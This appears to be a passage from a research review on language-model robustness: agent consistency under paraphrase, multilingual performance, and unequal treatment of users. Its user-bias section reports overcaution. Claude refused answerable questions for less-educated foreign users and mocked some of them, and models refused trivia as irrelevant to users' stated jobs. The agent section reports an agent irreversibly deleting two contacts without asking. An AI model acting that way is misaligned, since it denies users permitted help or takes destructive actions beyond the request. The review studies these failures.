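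Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. GPT-4o then wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. On τ-bench, the researchers also told the simulated customer to keep this style for the rest of the conversation.

Consistency between identical runs stayed low even as accuracy rose. Even the newest models were not reliably more consistent on both benchmarks, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, which would make their behaviour more variable.

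Paraphrasing requests reduced most leading models' accuracy only slightly on τ-bench, but several had pronounced drops on GAIA. The researchers' explanation is that an airline agent has only a few sensible actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage. An agent on the open web may respond to the same misreading with a different search, then base every later step on the wrong results. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

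Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the task. In one published example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase mentions France and asks about Paris, which spares the agent two steps of reasoning. Other paraphrases could have lost a detail that the agent needs. The researchers filtered out very short paraphrases but describe no human check of the rest, so such errors could explain part of the drop on GAIA.

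When the researchers simulated timeouts, server errors and similar faults in 20% of tool calls, most models kept nearly all their accuracy. They describe it as counterintuitive that an agent could cope with these faults and still make mistakes when an instruction is rephrased.

A simpler explanation, based on the published procedure, is that agents rarely see a fault. When one occurs, the testing software retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, of cases, so the agent sees a fault in only about 2% of its calls. An agent that makes 20 calls has about a 65% chance of seeing none. The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that agents handle tool failures well.

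Models also did well when the researchers changed the format of the data, for example by writing a departure time as 2:00 PM instead of 14:00:00. The researchers acknowledge that their changes cover only a small part of what agents encounter in practice.

GAIA sorts its tasks into three levels, mainly by the number of steps they need. Every model was less accurate on harder tasks, but robustness was not clearly related to difficulty. Rabanser and colleagues infer that robustness may depend more on a model's architecture or training than on its skill at the task, which is almost the opposite of what Ashury-Tahan and colleagues concluded. However, with only 165 tasks across the three levels, each sample is small, and the study could easily have missed a real trend.

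They also answer the objection that capable models will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model with 100% accuracy is trivially consistent, but current agents are far from that, and benchmark designers keep producing harder tests. Until then, equal accuracy can hide different patterns of failure, as with the two agents that scored 90%. If an agent fails predictably, an operator can identify the tasks it fails and route them to a person.

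This is a good reply for anyone deploying an agent now. The point about harder benchmarks is less persuasive, because a business with one fixed task can ignore next year's tests but still needs to know how close to perfect its model must be on that task before rewording stops mattering.

### How far do the two results conflict?

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | Rabanser and colleagues |
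|---|---|---|
| Models | 9 open-weight | 15 closed |
| Tasks | short answers to 600 questions | 191 agent tasks, many with several steps |
| Measure of robustness | same answer in all 24 configurations | accuracy after a change ÷ accuracy before, up to a limit of 1 |
| Main comparison | easy and hard datasets | older and newer models |

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Suppose a dataset contains some questions that a model always gets right and others on which its success is a coin toss in each configuration. If overall accuracy is 97%, only 6% of the questions can be coin tosses, so the model will give the same answer throughout on at least 94%. If accuracy is 76%, then 48% are coin tosses and strict agreement falls to about 52%. High accuracy leaves little room for disagreement. (Questions that a model gets right most of the time, but not always, can lower agreement further,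 which is how it could fall to 81% on IMDB.)

The accuracy ratio would be close to 1 in both cases because the model is equally accurate on average in every configuration. So strict agreement would rise with mastery while the ratio showed no trend, even if both research teams had tested the same model on the same questions.

Strict grading strengthens the link between accuracy and agreement. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues told models to give only the final answer and required an exact text match, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. A model that sometimes added an explanation was therefore scored as both less accurate and less consistent. The 92.4% may partly reflect how well the models followed that instruction.

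Strict agreement can also be harsher than the consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues used across repeated runs. An agent that gives five different wrong answers to a question is consistent by their measure, because it fails every time, but its answers never agree. Counting repeated failure as consistency probably helps to explain why some agents became more consistent on harder GAIA tasks.

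In the study by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, average accuracy ranged from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA, while the nine models were only 2 points apart on IMDB and 6 on BoolQ. Differences between datasets account for nearly 90% of the variance in accuracy across the 54 model-dataset pairs. The strong correlation between accuracy and robustness therefore mainly shows that models are more robust on easy datasets than on hard ones. It is much weaker evidence that a model will become more robust on a dataset as its accuracy there improves, and the two gpt-oss models differ widely in robustness despite almost equal accuracy.

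Long tasks could also make mastery harder to recognise. If an agent must get 20 steps right and has a 99% chance of success on each, it completes the task only 82% of the time, so it may be unreliable overall despite having nearly mastered every step. The mastery account could therefore be correct for single steps even if Rabanser and colleagues are right about agents.

The results therefore agree on the main point that models are more consistent on short questions that are easy for them. They conflict on whether robustness depends mainly on the task or on the model, and neither experiment can settle this.

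### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would use both measures on the same models and tasks. The models' accuracy on those tasks would range from about 50% to 99%, and each task would have several paraphrases that people had checked for equivalence. The researchers would also run the original wording as many times as there were paraphrases. If a model gave the same answer in 90% of repeated runs and in 75% of paraphrased ones, wording would account for the extra 15 points of disagreement.

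Researchers could then match models by their chance of answering each question correctly in its original wording. On the mastery account, two models with the same chance of success should lose the same amount of accuracy when the wording changes, and the loss should shrink towards zero as that chance approaches 100%. If one model kept losing more than the models matched with it across many unrelated tasks, robustness would depend partly on the model itself. Testing versions of one model saved at different points in its training would show whether robustness grows as the model learns a particular task.

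The researchers could test the effect of task length by dividing agent tasks into steps and presenting each step as a separate short question. If the success rates on these steps correctly predicted how often the agent finished the whole task, in both the original and the paraphrased wording, small errors adding up would be enough to explain the agent's fragility. If the agent did worse than predicted, the cause would probably be its planning or its response to its own earlier mistakes.

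### Which changes matter most?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that no kind of change stood out, and they treat their changes as different ways of adding noise. However, they tested a narrow set of changes. FLUKE, a collection of tests by Otmakhova and colleagues, has 17 kinds, and the damage they caused depended heavily on the task. The table gives the average percentage of results that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

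| Change | Finding names in a text | Working out whom a pronoun refers to | School mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Capital letters | 11.5 | 7.6 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Word substitution | 6.5 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| Active to passive | 7.7 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Negation | 7.4 | 24.4 | 12.8 | 23.2 |

Many of these differences make sense. Capital letters help identify names, and turning "Billy beat Tommy" into "Tommy was beaten by Billy" changes the order of the names a pronoun might refer to. More strangely, capital letters affected instruction-following because models often confused the instruction's own capitalization with its rules about capitalization.

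The figures for negation need a different interpretation because adding "not" to a mathematics problem can change its correct answer. An error there may mean that the model ignored the change, which Otmakhova and colleagues see as a sign that models had memorised the original problems. That is a serious fault, but a different one from sensitivity to harmless rewording. The scores also include any changes in answer that would have occurred if the model had been given the same text twice, so the smallest values in the table may be mostly noise.

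Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were not consistently more robust than other large models. In school mathematics, altering the text changed an average of 1.6% of GPT-5's results and 2.0% of DeepSeek R1's, compared with 2.7% to 5.5% for the other large models. When the task was to find names, it changed 9.3% and 13.0% of their results, compared with 6.4% to 7.5% for the others. Telling GPT-5 that someone had altered the text, and how, did not consistently help.

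Larger models had fewer changed results, but only up to a point. On school mathematics, the average share of changed results fell from 10.8% for the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters to 4.2% for the 70-billion model, but was 5.5% for the 405-billion model. The improvement from the smallest model to the middle one fits the mastery account. Negation still changed 18% of the largest model's results, so its mastery did not include noticing when the problem had become a different one.

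Moving parts of a prompt around may do more harm than changing its words. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on four office tasks: summarising support cases, summarising chats, answering questions from documents, and extracting details to fill in a form. They built the tests from 420 computing problems, such as a failed login or a blocked file transfer. As a baseline, they ran identical prompts twice and measured how much the answers differed.

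The score falls when a change to the prompt alters both the content and the quality of an answer, whether the quality gets worse or better. Repeating the same prompt gave an average score of 94.3 out of 100. Everyday edits to spelling, spacing, punctuation, tone and phrasing lowered the average by 8.8 points, and asking for a particular output format lowered it by 10.3. Changing the order of the instructions, documents or other sections lowered it by 18.0. Two models accounted for much of the uncertainty in the 18.0 figure, because their scores for reordered prompts varied widely across five runs.

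Some failures were specific to one model and one format. Ministral 3 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, came third overall with 89.4 points but scored 58.0 when writing YAML, a common format for structured data. Gemma 3 12B, from Google, could not produce valid XML at all. A company that needed those formats would not see either problem in an average score.

Larger models were more robust than smaller ones within the same family, but size did not predict robustness well across families. Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.5, almost 20 points below Ministral, which has about the same number of parameters. This gap does not establish that robustness belongs to the model, because the score measures change rather than skill, and Ministral may simply have been better at the tasks. GPT-4.1 ranked second, but it also wrote the test data and graded most of the answers, which is a reason to be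 cautious about its rank.

Bogavelli and colleagues distinguish changes to the template, which a company writes once, from changes to the text that its users type. The company can test an order for its instructions and keep it fixed, but it can't control how users phrase their questions. The smaller loss from everyday edits may therefore cause more trouble in practice than the larger loss from reordering the instructions.

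## Which capabilities carry over from English to other languages?

The best models of 2026 do school mathematics and science almost as well when the questions are translated from English, even into low-resource languages (those with little text available for training). Their performance drops more on translated tasks that require them to use tools, and small models can lose more than half their accuracy on ordinary questions.

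Suppose the hospital's model is given the dosing problem in Swahili. It has to understand the question, recall any facts it needs, work out the volume, and write an answer that the nurse can follow. The model could fail at any of these four steps, and each failure has a different remedy. For example, translating questions into English first would help a model that misunderstands Swahili, but not one that finds the right answer and writes it in garbled Swahili.

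### How large is the gap in current models?

*DEEPSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 12 Southeast Asian languages, with professionals translating any test that wasn't already available in a language. The table compares each model's English score with its average score across eight low-resource languages, including Khmer, Lao, Burmese and Javanese. The last column shows an error score for translation from English, where lower is better.

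| Model | School mathematics | School science | Questions about a passage | Translation errors: high-resource / low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 → 96.4 | 86.5 → 86.1 | 87.9 → 81.7 | 2.4 / 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 → 95.4 | 84.9 → 82.6 | 87.1 → 80.3 | 2.6 / 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.4 → 92.8 | 85.3 → 83.3 | 73.8 → 65.8 | 2.4 / 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0 → 83.6 | 79.2 → 71.5 | 85.5 → 73.9 | 2.9 / 6.1 |
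| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.6 → 38.8 | 52.0 → 24.5 | 71.1 → 37.2 | 5.9 / 14.8 |

The three leading models lost less than 4 points in mathematics and science, while Llama 3.1 8B lost more than half its accuracy in both. Google made the benchmark and its model leads most columns, but the models from Anthropic and OpenAI show much the same pattern.

The leading models' scores drop more outside English on questions about a passage, even though the passage contains the answer. Part of the reason may be the scoring, which counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. GPT-5.6 Luna often paraphrased the passage when it should have copied from it, which lowered its score in English too. Translation errors, and questions that become harder in translation, can also widen the gap between English and other languages in any test of this kind.

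### Understanding the question

Researchers can isolate understanding by changing the language of the question while keeping the language of the reasoning fixed. Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) did this in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, using six copies of one base model, Qwen3-8B. They trained each copy on about 500,000 examples in a different language: English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese or Swahili. Each copy learned to write its reasoning trace (the intermediate text before the answer) in the language it was trained on, and it kept doing so when the question was in English.

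Lasbordes and colleagues then gave the five non-English copies the same tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming in English and in each copy's own language. All five scored higher in English, although their extra training had included no English. The difference was 1.3 to 1.4 points for Spanish, German and French, 3.7 for Chinese and 5.5 for Swahili. The researchers think the base model had probably been trained on far more English than Swahili, and that the later training could not make up for this.

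Larger models seem to misunderstand mathematics problems only rarely. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) sorted by hand the errors that a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters made on competition problems in 11 languages. Most were mistakes in logic or arithmetic, including all of those in French, Russian and Thai. Models may misunderstand everyday requests more often, because these can be less explicit than competition problems and their meaning can depend on a single preposition.

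### Recalling facts

The evidence on recall is less clear. Skorobogat and colleagues also sorted the model's errors on INCLUDE, a multiple-choice test of regional knowledge. In Bengali and Chinese, more than 96% of the errors came from wrong or missing facts. However, INCLUDE asks different questions in each language, so we can't tell from these errors whether the model would have known the same facts in English.

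The comparison is fairer for school science because Han and colleagues asked the same questions in every language. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored almost as well in low-resource languages as in English, so it could evidently recall nearly all the same biology, chemistry and physics.

A smaller model may have more trouble retrieving facts when the prompt is in another language. Lasbordes and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B to take questions in one language and reason in English. The Swahili copy scored 5 points below the French copy on school mathematics but 12 points below it on general knowledge. Since both reasoned in English, and the Swahili copy could follow most of the mathematics questions, the larger gap suggests that it had trouble retrieving facts from a Swahili prompt. But it scored only 2 points below the French copy on graduate-level science, which also requires facts, so another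 possible cause is unfamiliar vocabulary in the general-knowledge test. Asking both copies for the same simple facts, each in its own language, would help to distinguish between these causes.

### Reasoning in another language

Most open reasoning models write their traces in English whatever the language of the question. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Input Understanding*, varied the languages of the question and the trace separately. They used PolyMath, a set of translated mathematics problems with 125 at each difficulty level. To control the language of the trace, they wrote its opening words themselves, such as a statement in Swahili that the model would think in Swahili.

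Qwen3-4B solved 53.6% of the medium problems when both the question and the trace were in English. It solved 29.2% when only the question was in Swahili or Telugu, and 2.0% when only the trace was. Accuracy fell much less, to an average of 44.5%, when the trace was in a language with plenty of training text, such as French or Chinese.

Accuracy suffered more on harder problems. With traces in Swahili or Telugu, the larger Qwen3-8B solved 68.0% of the easy problems, 13.2% of the medium ones and 3.2% of the hard ones. The accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model from another family fell from 50.4% to 12.8% on the medium problems.

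Zhang and colleagues also examined how the reasoning went wrong. For each problem, one language model wrote five English solutions, and another turned each solution into a graph. The points in the graph were intermediate results, and the arrows showed which results depended on which. The second model then checked each trace against the graphs for three things:

- how many of the intermediate results it established;
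- how many of the dependencies it respected;
- how many of its steps were harmful, such as a contradiction or a pointless repetition.

Traces in low-resource languages tended to be worse on all three. In its Swahili trace for one problem about a discount and a tax, the model never worked out the discounted price. It calculated the tax on the full price, then repeated itself without reaching an answer. Restarting traces that had begun to loop improved accuracy in low-resource languages, as did giving the model the known quantities and general formulas.

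The experiment by Lasbordes and colleagues suggests that these results reflect a lack of practice rather than an inability to do mathematics in Swahili. For each of five languages, they trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same questions, one to reason in that language and the other to reason in English. The copies that reasoned in the local language scored only 1.9 to 3.5 points lower on average.

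The Swahili copy was 3.5 points behind overall, but 12 points behind on competition mathematics. The studies used different tests, so their figures are not directly comparable, but it seems likely that training would remove much of the loss that Zhang and colleagues found. Long, difficult problems would probably still be harder in Swahili.

### A shared core in the middle layers

Lasbordes and colleagues propose an explanation for why reasoning can transfer at all. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers that represent the text. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. For each layer, the researchers measured how training in language X had changed the parameters:

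Δ(X) = parameters after training in X − parameters before training

They then compared the changes for every pair of languages, X and Y, using cosine similarity:

similarity = Δ(X)·Δ(Y) / (‖Δ(X)‖ ‖Δ(Y)‖)

The similarity is 1 if training moved the parameters in the same direction for both languages, and 0 if the two directions are unrelated. On average, it was low in the first and last layers and about 0.6 in layers 13 to 22. Lasbordes and colleagues conclude that the middle layers do much of the reasoning in a way that hardly depends on language, while the outer layers handle what is specific to each language.

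They tested this by replacing layers 13 to 22 of the French copy with the same layers from the English copy, without further training. The French copy still reasoned in French, and its average score rose from 72.4% to 74.7%. The copy that took French questions and reasoned in English scored 75.0%, so the swap closed 89% of the gap between French and English reasoning. It closed 83% of the gap for German, 60% for Swahili and 27% for Chinese. After the swap, the Spanish copy scored slightly higher than the copy that took Spanish questions and reasoned in English.

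The results depended on which layers were replaced. Replacing only early layers brought little improvement, and extending the replacement past layer 22 made the French copy stop reasoning in French. With the original range, about 60% of the Chinese traces switched to English partway through, so the researchers replaced only layers 13 to 20 for Chinese.

Giving the French copy middle layers from the German or Chinese copy did not improve it. Lasbordes and colleagues think the English layers reason better because the base model already represented ideas in a way close to English. But the English copy learned from the original examples and the others from machine translations, so better training data could explain some of its advantage.

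The swap also does not account for the difficulty of understanding Swahili questions, and the Swahili copy remained about 9 points behind on competition mathematics. The percentages are large but the gaps are small, and 89% of the French gap is only 2.4 points. Similar changes to the parameters do not prove that the layers perform the same computation in every language. The researchers checked the method on only one other base model, a smaller one, in French.

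### New names and numbers

A model can also solve a translated problem because it has seen the original. *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) turned 248 school mathematics problems into templates in nine languages, then created five versions of each with new names, new numbers or both. Native speakers supplied local names and checked the translations. Some versions also include an irrelevant sentence.

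Changing only the names in the problems made little difference to accuracy, but changing the numbers often lowered it considerably. The table gives accuracy on the original problems, then on versions with new numbers.

| Model | English | Chinese | Swahili | Igbo | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8 → 83.1 | 89.9 → 78.0 | 91.5 → 80.3 | 81.5 → 68.6 | 65.3 → 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 98.0 → 94.4 | 93.5 → 93.2 | 97.6 → 93.0 | 89.9 → 82.1 | 77.8 → 70.6 |
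| DeepSeek V3 | 98.4 → 92.7 | 92.3 → 89.9 | 90.7 → 86.3 | 73.8 → 64.6 | 48.0 → 38.0 |

With new numbers, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 11 to 14 points in every language shown, so its loss hardly depended on language. The other two models lost more in Igbo and Twi than in English. The models were prompted to reason in English, so the extra loss probably doesn't come from reasoning in Igbo or Twi. It may arise because a model can recognise a familiar problem and recall its answer even if it only half understands the question, but has to understand every detail when the numbers are new. The new numbers may also make the arithmetic harder, which would lower scores in all languages.

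Xu and colleagues conclude that models are more robust in high-resource languages, but there are exceptions. When questions were given new numbers and an irrelevant sentence, five closed models lost a median of 13.5 points in Twi and 8.8 in English, but only 7.5 in Swahili. All the models had their thinking mode off or at its lowest setting, so they might lose less in normal use.

### Writing the answer

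Mathematics and multiple-choice tests require only a number or a letter as an answer, so they don't show whether a model can write a clear paragraph in Korean. Round-trip translation can test this. The model translates an English passage into another language and back, and a judge compares the result with the original. The judge needs to understand only English, and nobody has to write a reference translation.

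Skorobogat and colleagues built such a test, called Lost in Translation, from 200 texts that include academic abstracts, slang, and passages whose meaning depends on tone or implication. A language model scores each result out of 100, and a score of at least 80 generally means the translation is fit for use. The best open models scored above 88 on routes through high-resource languages but below 50 on routes through low-resource ones.

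They then compared three tests with ratings from LMArena, a website where people choose between the answers of two models. They used three open models, each with and without extended reasoning. The ranking of these six variants by round-trip scores was almost the same as the users' ranking, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation with the users' ranking was −0.09 for a translated set of competition problems and −0.26 for INCLUDE.

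With only six variants, a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ by one swap between neighbours. The match is close, but the variants come in three closely related pairs, so it is limited evidence that the result would hold for other models. A round trip can also miss some faults, such as Korean that a reader would find stilted but the model can still translate back correctly.

Scores on the translated mathematics test and INCLUDE correlated closely with scores on English tests of the same subjects (0.94 and 0.83, respectively). Skorobogat and colleagues infer that a better score on such tests may mostly reflect better mathematical ability or wider knowledge. Models also tend to reason in English during these tests, so a correct answer shows only that the model understood the question and could select or state a short answer.

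Developers still rely mostly on single-question knowledge tests such as Global MMLU for the multilingual results they report for leading systems, as *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, August 2026) observed. The paper found no multilingual results in the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which is the report the developer published with the model.

### Agents in ten languages

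Caciolai and colleagues wanted to know whether agents work as well outside English. They translated GAIA2, a benchmark in which an agent uses apps such as email and a calendar on a simulated phone. The languages were French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin Chinese, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. The tasks cover four capabilities:

- execution, or carrying out a series of actions, such as saving 13 flats and emailing a broker their average price;
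- search, or finding information in the apps;
- adaptability, or adjusting when something changes during the task;
- ambiguity, or noticing that a request is unclear and asking about it.

Each agent attempted 160 tasks per capability in each language. It had three tries at each task and passed if at least one succeeded (pass@3). Software compared the agent's actions with a reference list, and a language model judged any text the agent wrote. The table shows the average English score and the points lost in the other ten languages.

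| Agent | English score | Execution | Search | Adaptability | Ambiguity | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 9.3 | 12.6 | 2.6 | 11.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 14.1 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 10.1 | 8.6 | 2.3 | 14.0 | 8.8 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5 | 17.3 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3 | 12.3 | 16.1 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2 | 22.3 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 6.2 | 12.0 |
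| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 56.6 | 27.0 | 20.6 | 16.3 | 9.5 | 18.4 |
| Average | 66.0 | 16.1 | 12.3 | 8.3 | 10.3 | 11.8 |

Agents lost the most points on execution. They lost fewer points on ambiguity than on search, but their English scores on ambiguity were much lower to begin with. As a share of their English scores, they lost 25% on ambiguity, 21% on execution, and 14% on both search and adaptability.

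Hindi, Japanese and Mandarin were generally the hardest languages. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, for example, completed 69% of the execution tasks in English and 28% in Hindi. A shortage of training text cannot fully explain this, because Mandarin and Japanese have plenty. Caciolai and colleagues found that, when calling a tool, agents sometimes failed to allow for the different forms a name can take in another script.

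### Why execution and ambiguity suffer

For three of the agents, the researchers recorded the first check that each failed attempt failed. Outside English, the rate of failures caused by a wrong number of actions rose by 10.6 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 5.7 for Kimi 2.6 and 5.3 for GPT-5.4. The rate of failures caused by the wording of messages rose by 3.4 to 6.2 points. Failures on quantity and category checks barely changed. Execution tasks require many actions, so agents have more chances to skip an action or take an extra one.

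Ambiguity tasks can depend on small grammatical cues. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete "my contact from the US", but the phone contains two American contacts. In English, the singular noun shows that the request doesn't match the phone's contacts, and in all three attempts Claude asked which contact the user meant. The Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian translations did not mark the noun as singular. Claude read the request as covering both contacts and deleted them, so it failed every attempt in those languages.

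Caciolai and colleagues treat deleting both contacts as a serious error because the agent cannot undo it. But if a native speaker could also read the translated request as asking for both deletions, the translation has changed the request, and the agent's interpretation may be reasonable. Asking first would still be safer.

Other failures came from the translation or the marking. In one task, the user asked for events whose titles begin with "Research", but the Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese translations referred to job titles, so Claude found nothing. In Indonesian, Claude completed the task with 13 flats but saved one of them twice, and the software marked the attempt as a failure because of the extra action.

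To estimate how common such cases are, the researchers had a language model compare Claude's failed attempts with successful English ones. It attributed 55% of the gap to Claude's own mistakes, 35% to translation and 10% to the marking. People reviewed 140 of these judgements and agreed with 91%. This breakdown covers only Claude, and the other agents may have failed for different reasons.

Claude also became less consistent outside English. Its score fell by 9.1 points when only one of three attempts had to succeed, 14.0 points for a single attempt, and 17.5 points when all three had to succeed. It could often still do the task, but a user who tried only once was more likely to see it fail.

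More reasoning effort recovered little of the loss. Caciolai and colleagues ran Claude at two high effort settings in Italian, Japanese and Turkish. The average gap was 9.2 points at the lower setting and 7.8 at the higher one. Nearly all the improvement was in adaptability, where a gap of about 5 points disappeared. The gaps in execution and search narrowed by less than a point, and the gap in ambiguity grew by about one. They didn't include a low setting, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the first increase in effort helps.

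Larger models did not close the gap between English and the other languages either. Across four sizes of Qwen 3.5, the average English score rose from 17.8% for the weakest model to 31.6% for the strongest, and the gap grew from 8 to 13 points. As a share of the English score, though, the gap fell slightly, from 45% to 40%.

### Skill and manner

A model can do a task equally well in two languages but approach it differently. In languages other than English, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6 all used a larger share of their tool calls to look things up and a smaller share to make changes. For Claude, the share that made changes fell from 32.1% in English to 29.9%. Caciolai and colleagues interpret this as a sign of poorer understanding, although an agent that is unsure what a user wants has good reason to check before acting.

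Differences in manner can also appear in ordinary conversation. In July 2026, Anthropic published a study of the values that Claude expresses in different languages, based on 309,815 conversations in 20 languages. The study summarised these values along four axes, which together capture about 15% of the variation, so two languages could have similar positions on all four and still differ in other ways.

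Data from real conversations also make it hard to separate language from topic. If people ask for medical advice more often in one language and programming help more often in another, the model may express different values in the two languages for that reason alone.

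## Does a model work equally well for every user?

Language models often serve some users worse than others, for two reasons. A model may respond differently depending on signs of who is asking, and users differ in what they tell the model and how they use its answer. The first effect is smaller in the stronger models that researchers have tested, but the second was still large in tests of leading models from late 2025.

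If the nurse and the patient's frightened daughter send the same dosing problem, each with one line added about who they are, and the model miscalculates the dose only for the daughter, it is reacting to her description. If the daughter forgets to mention the concentration, or misreads an answer of 25.5 as 2.55, she ends up with the wrong dose even though the model treated her as it treated the nurse. Further training might fix the first problem, but the second needs a model that asks for the missing fact, or a clearer way of showing the answer.

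### Reactions to who is asking

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short invented user biographies before multiple-choice questions. In one comparison, the biographies listed the same hobbies in very similar language and differed only in the user's schooling and country. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 science exam questions.

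| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed with these biographies. Less schooling lowered Claude's accuracy by 2 points for an American user and 25 for an Iranian, so the effect of education depended heavily on country. Llama's accuracy fell with every biography, including that of the educated American, which suggests that the extra text itself interfered with its answers. But on a second test, about common misconceptions, Llama scored higher with these biographies than without one.

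Another biography in the study introduced Alexei, from a small Russian village, in broken English. Claude refused 10.9% of questions when the biography described a less educated foreign user, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It declined to tell some of these users about nuclear power or ovulation, although it answered the same questions correctly for other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 44% of the responses they checked for less educated users to be condescending or mocking. In some of these, Claude imitated the user's broken English.

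Claude was evidently able to answer the questions, so its refusals reflect a disposition rather than a missing capability, but Alexei goes without an answer either way.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the user biographies in their study are caricatures and that few people introduce themselves this way before asking a question. Alexei's biography also combines little schooling with non-standard English, so we can't tell from his results which of the two Claude reacted to. An evaluator could test dialect alone by dropping the biography and writing the same question in standard English and in the dialect.

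All three models date from 2024 or earlier. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, some of them newer, on factual questions whose answers don't depend on the user. The prompts described the user in a sentence, for example as "an aspiring shipbroker", and told the model to be an objective question-answering assistant. The table compares the accuracy of four of the models with no description and with one chosen at random.

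| Model | Trivia | Biomedical research questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 87.6 → 60.0 | 40.2 → 18.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.8 → 92.3 | 53.2 → 44.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.1 → 88.3 | 49.4 → 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3 → 93.3 | 45.1 → 41.8 |

The three stronger models lost almost nothing on trivia, but 3 to 9 points on the biomedical questions. Akpinar and colleagues analysed 2,000 cases in which a random description had changed whether the answer was right. In 868 of them, the model replied that it did not know something it could answer without the description. In 206, it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. For example, one model replied to a user described as a professional swimmer that the inventor of the hovercraft had nothing to do with swimming. When a user described as a safecracker asked which country calls its parliament the Vouli, the model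 replied that it could not help with safecracking.

Some user descriptions also lowered the accuracy of a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It correctly answered 31.5% of a set of obscure factual questions with no description, 14.5% when users were described as credulous and 16.0% when they were described as sceptical. Part of this drop may be reasonable. One sceptical user was described as accepting no claim without primary sources, and a model that can't supply them may be right to decline, even though declining earns no credit on the test.

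User descriptions that matched a question's topic sometimes raised accuracy, but they could also reveal part of the answer. For a question about where a researcher had studied medicine, one invented user was writing a thesis about German universities. Higher scores with such descriptions are therefore weak evidence that models work better for experts.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

People often start with a vague request and add details later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) simulated this by splitting 600 complete requests from existing benchmarks into parts. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one part per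 message.

The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task and ran each conversation ten times. When a request was split across several messages, the models scored on average 39% lower than when it arrived complete. GPT-4.1 fell from 92% to 71% on school mathematics and from 93% to 46% on database queries. When the same parts came as a list in one message, the models kept 95% of their original score, so rewording the requests explains little of the loss. In a smaller test with two models, splitting a request into two parts was enough to lower scores.

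Models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then rely on their guesses. For example, a model given only a rate of 20 snowballs an hour and a target of 60 might answer three hours. Once it is told that some snowballs melt, it should change its answer to five hours, but it may keep building on its earlier answer.

Laban and colleagues attribute most of the loss to unreliability rather than lower aptitude. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores over repeated runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability more than doubled.

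These measures are too coarse for tasks with right-or-wrong answers, which made up four of the six kinds of task. A model that succeeds in eight of ten runs has a 90th percentile score of 100 and a 10th percentile score of 0, and so does a model that succeeds in only two. A model's chance of success could fall from 80% to 20% without changing either measure, so the modest drop in aptitude doesn't mean that the models remained nearly as capable in conversation.

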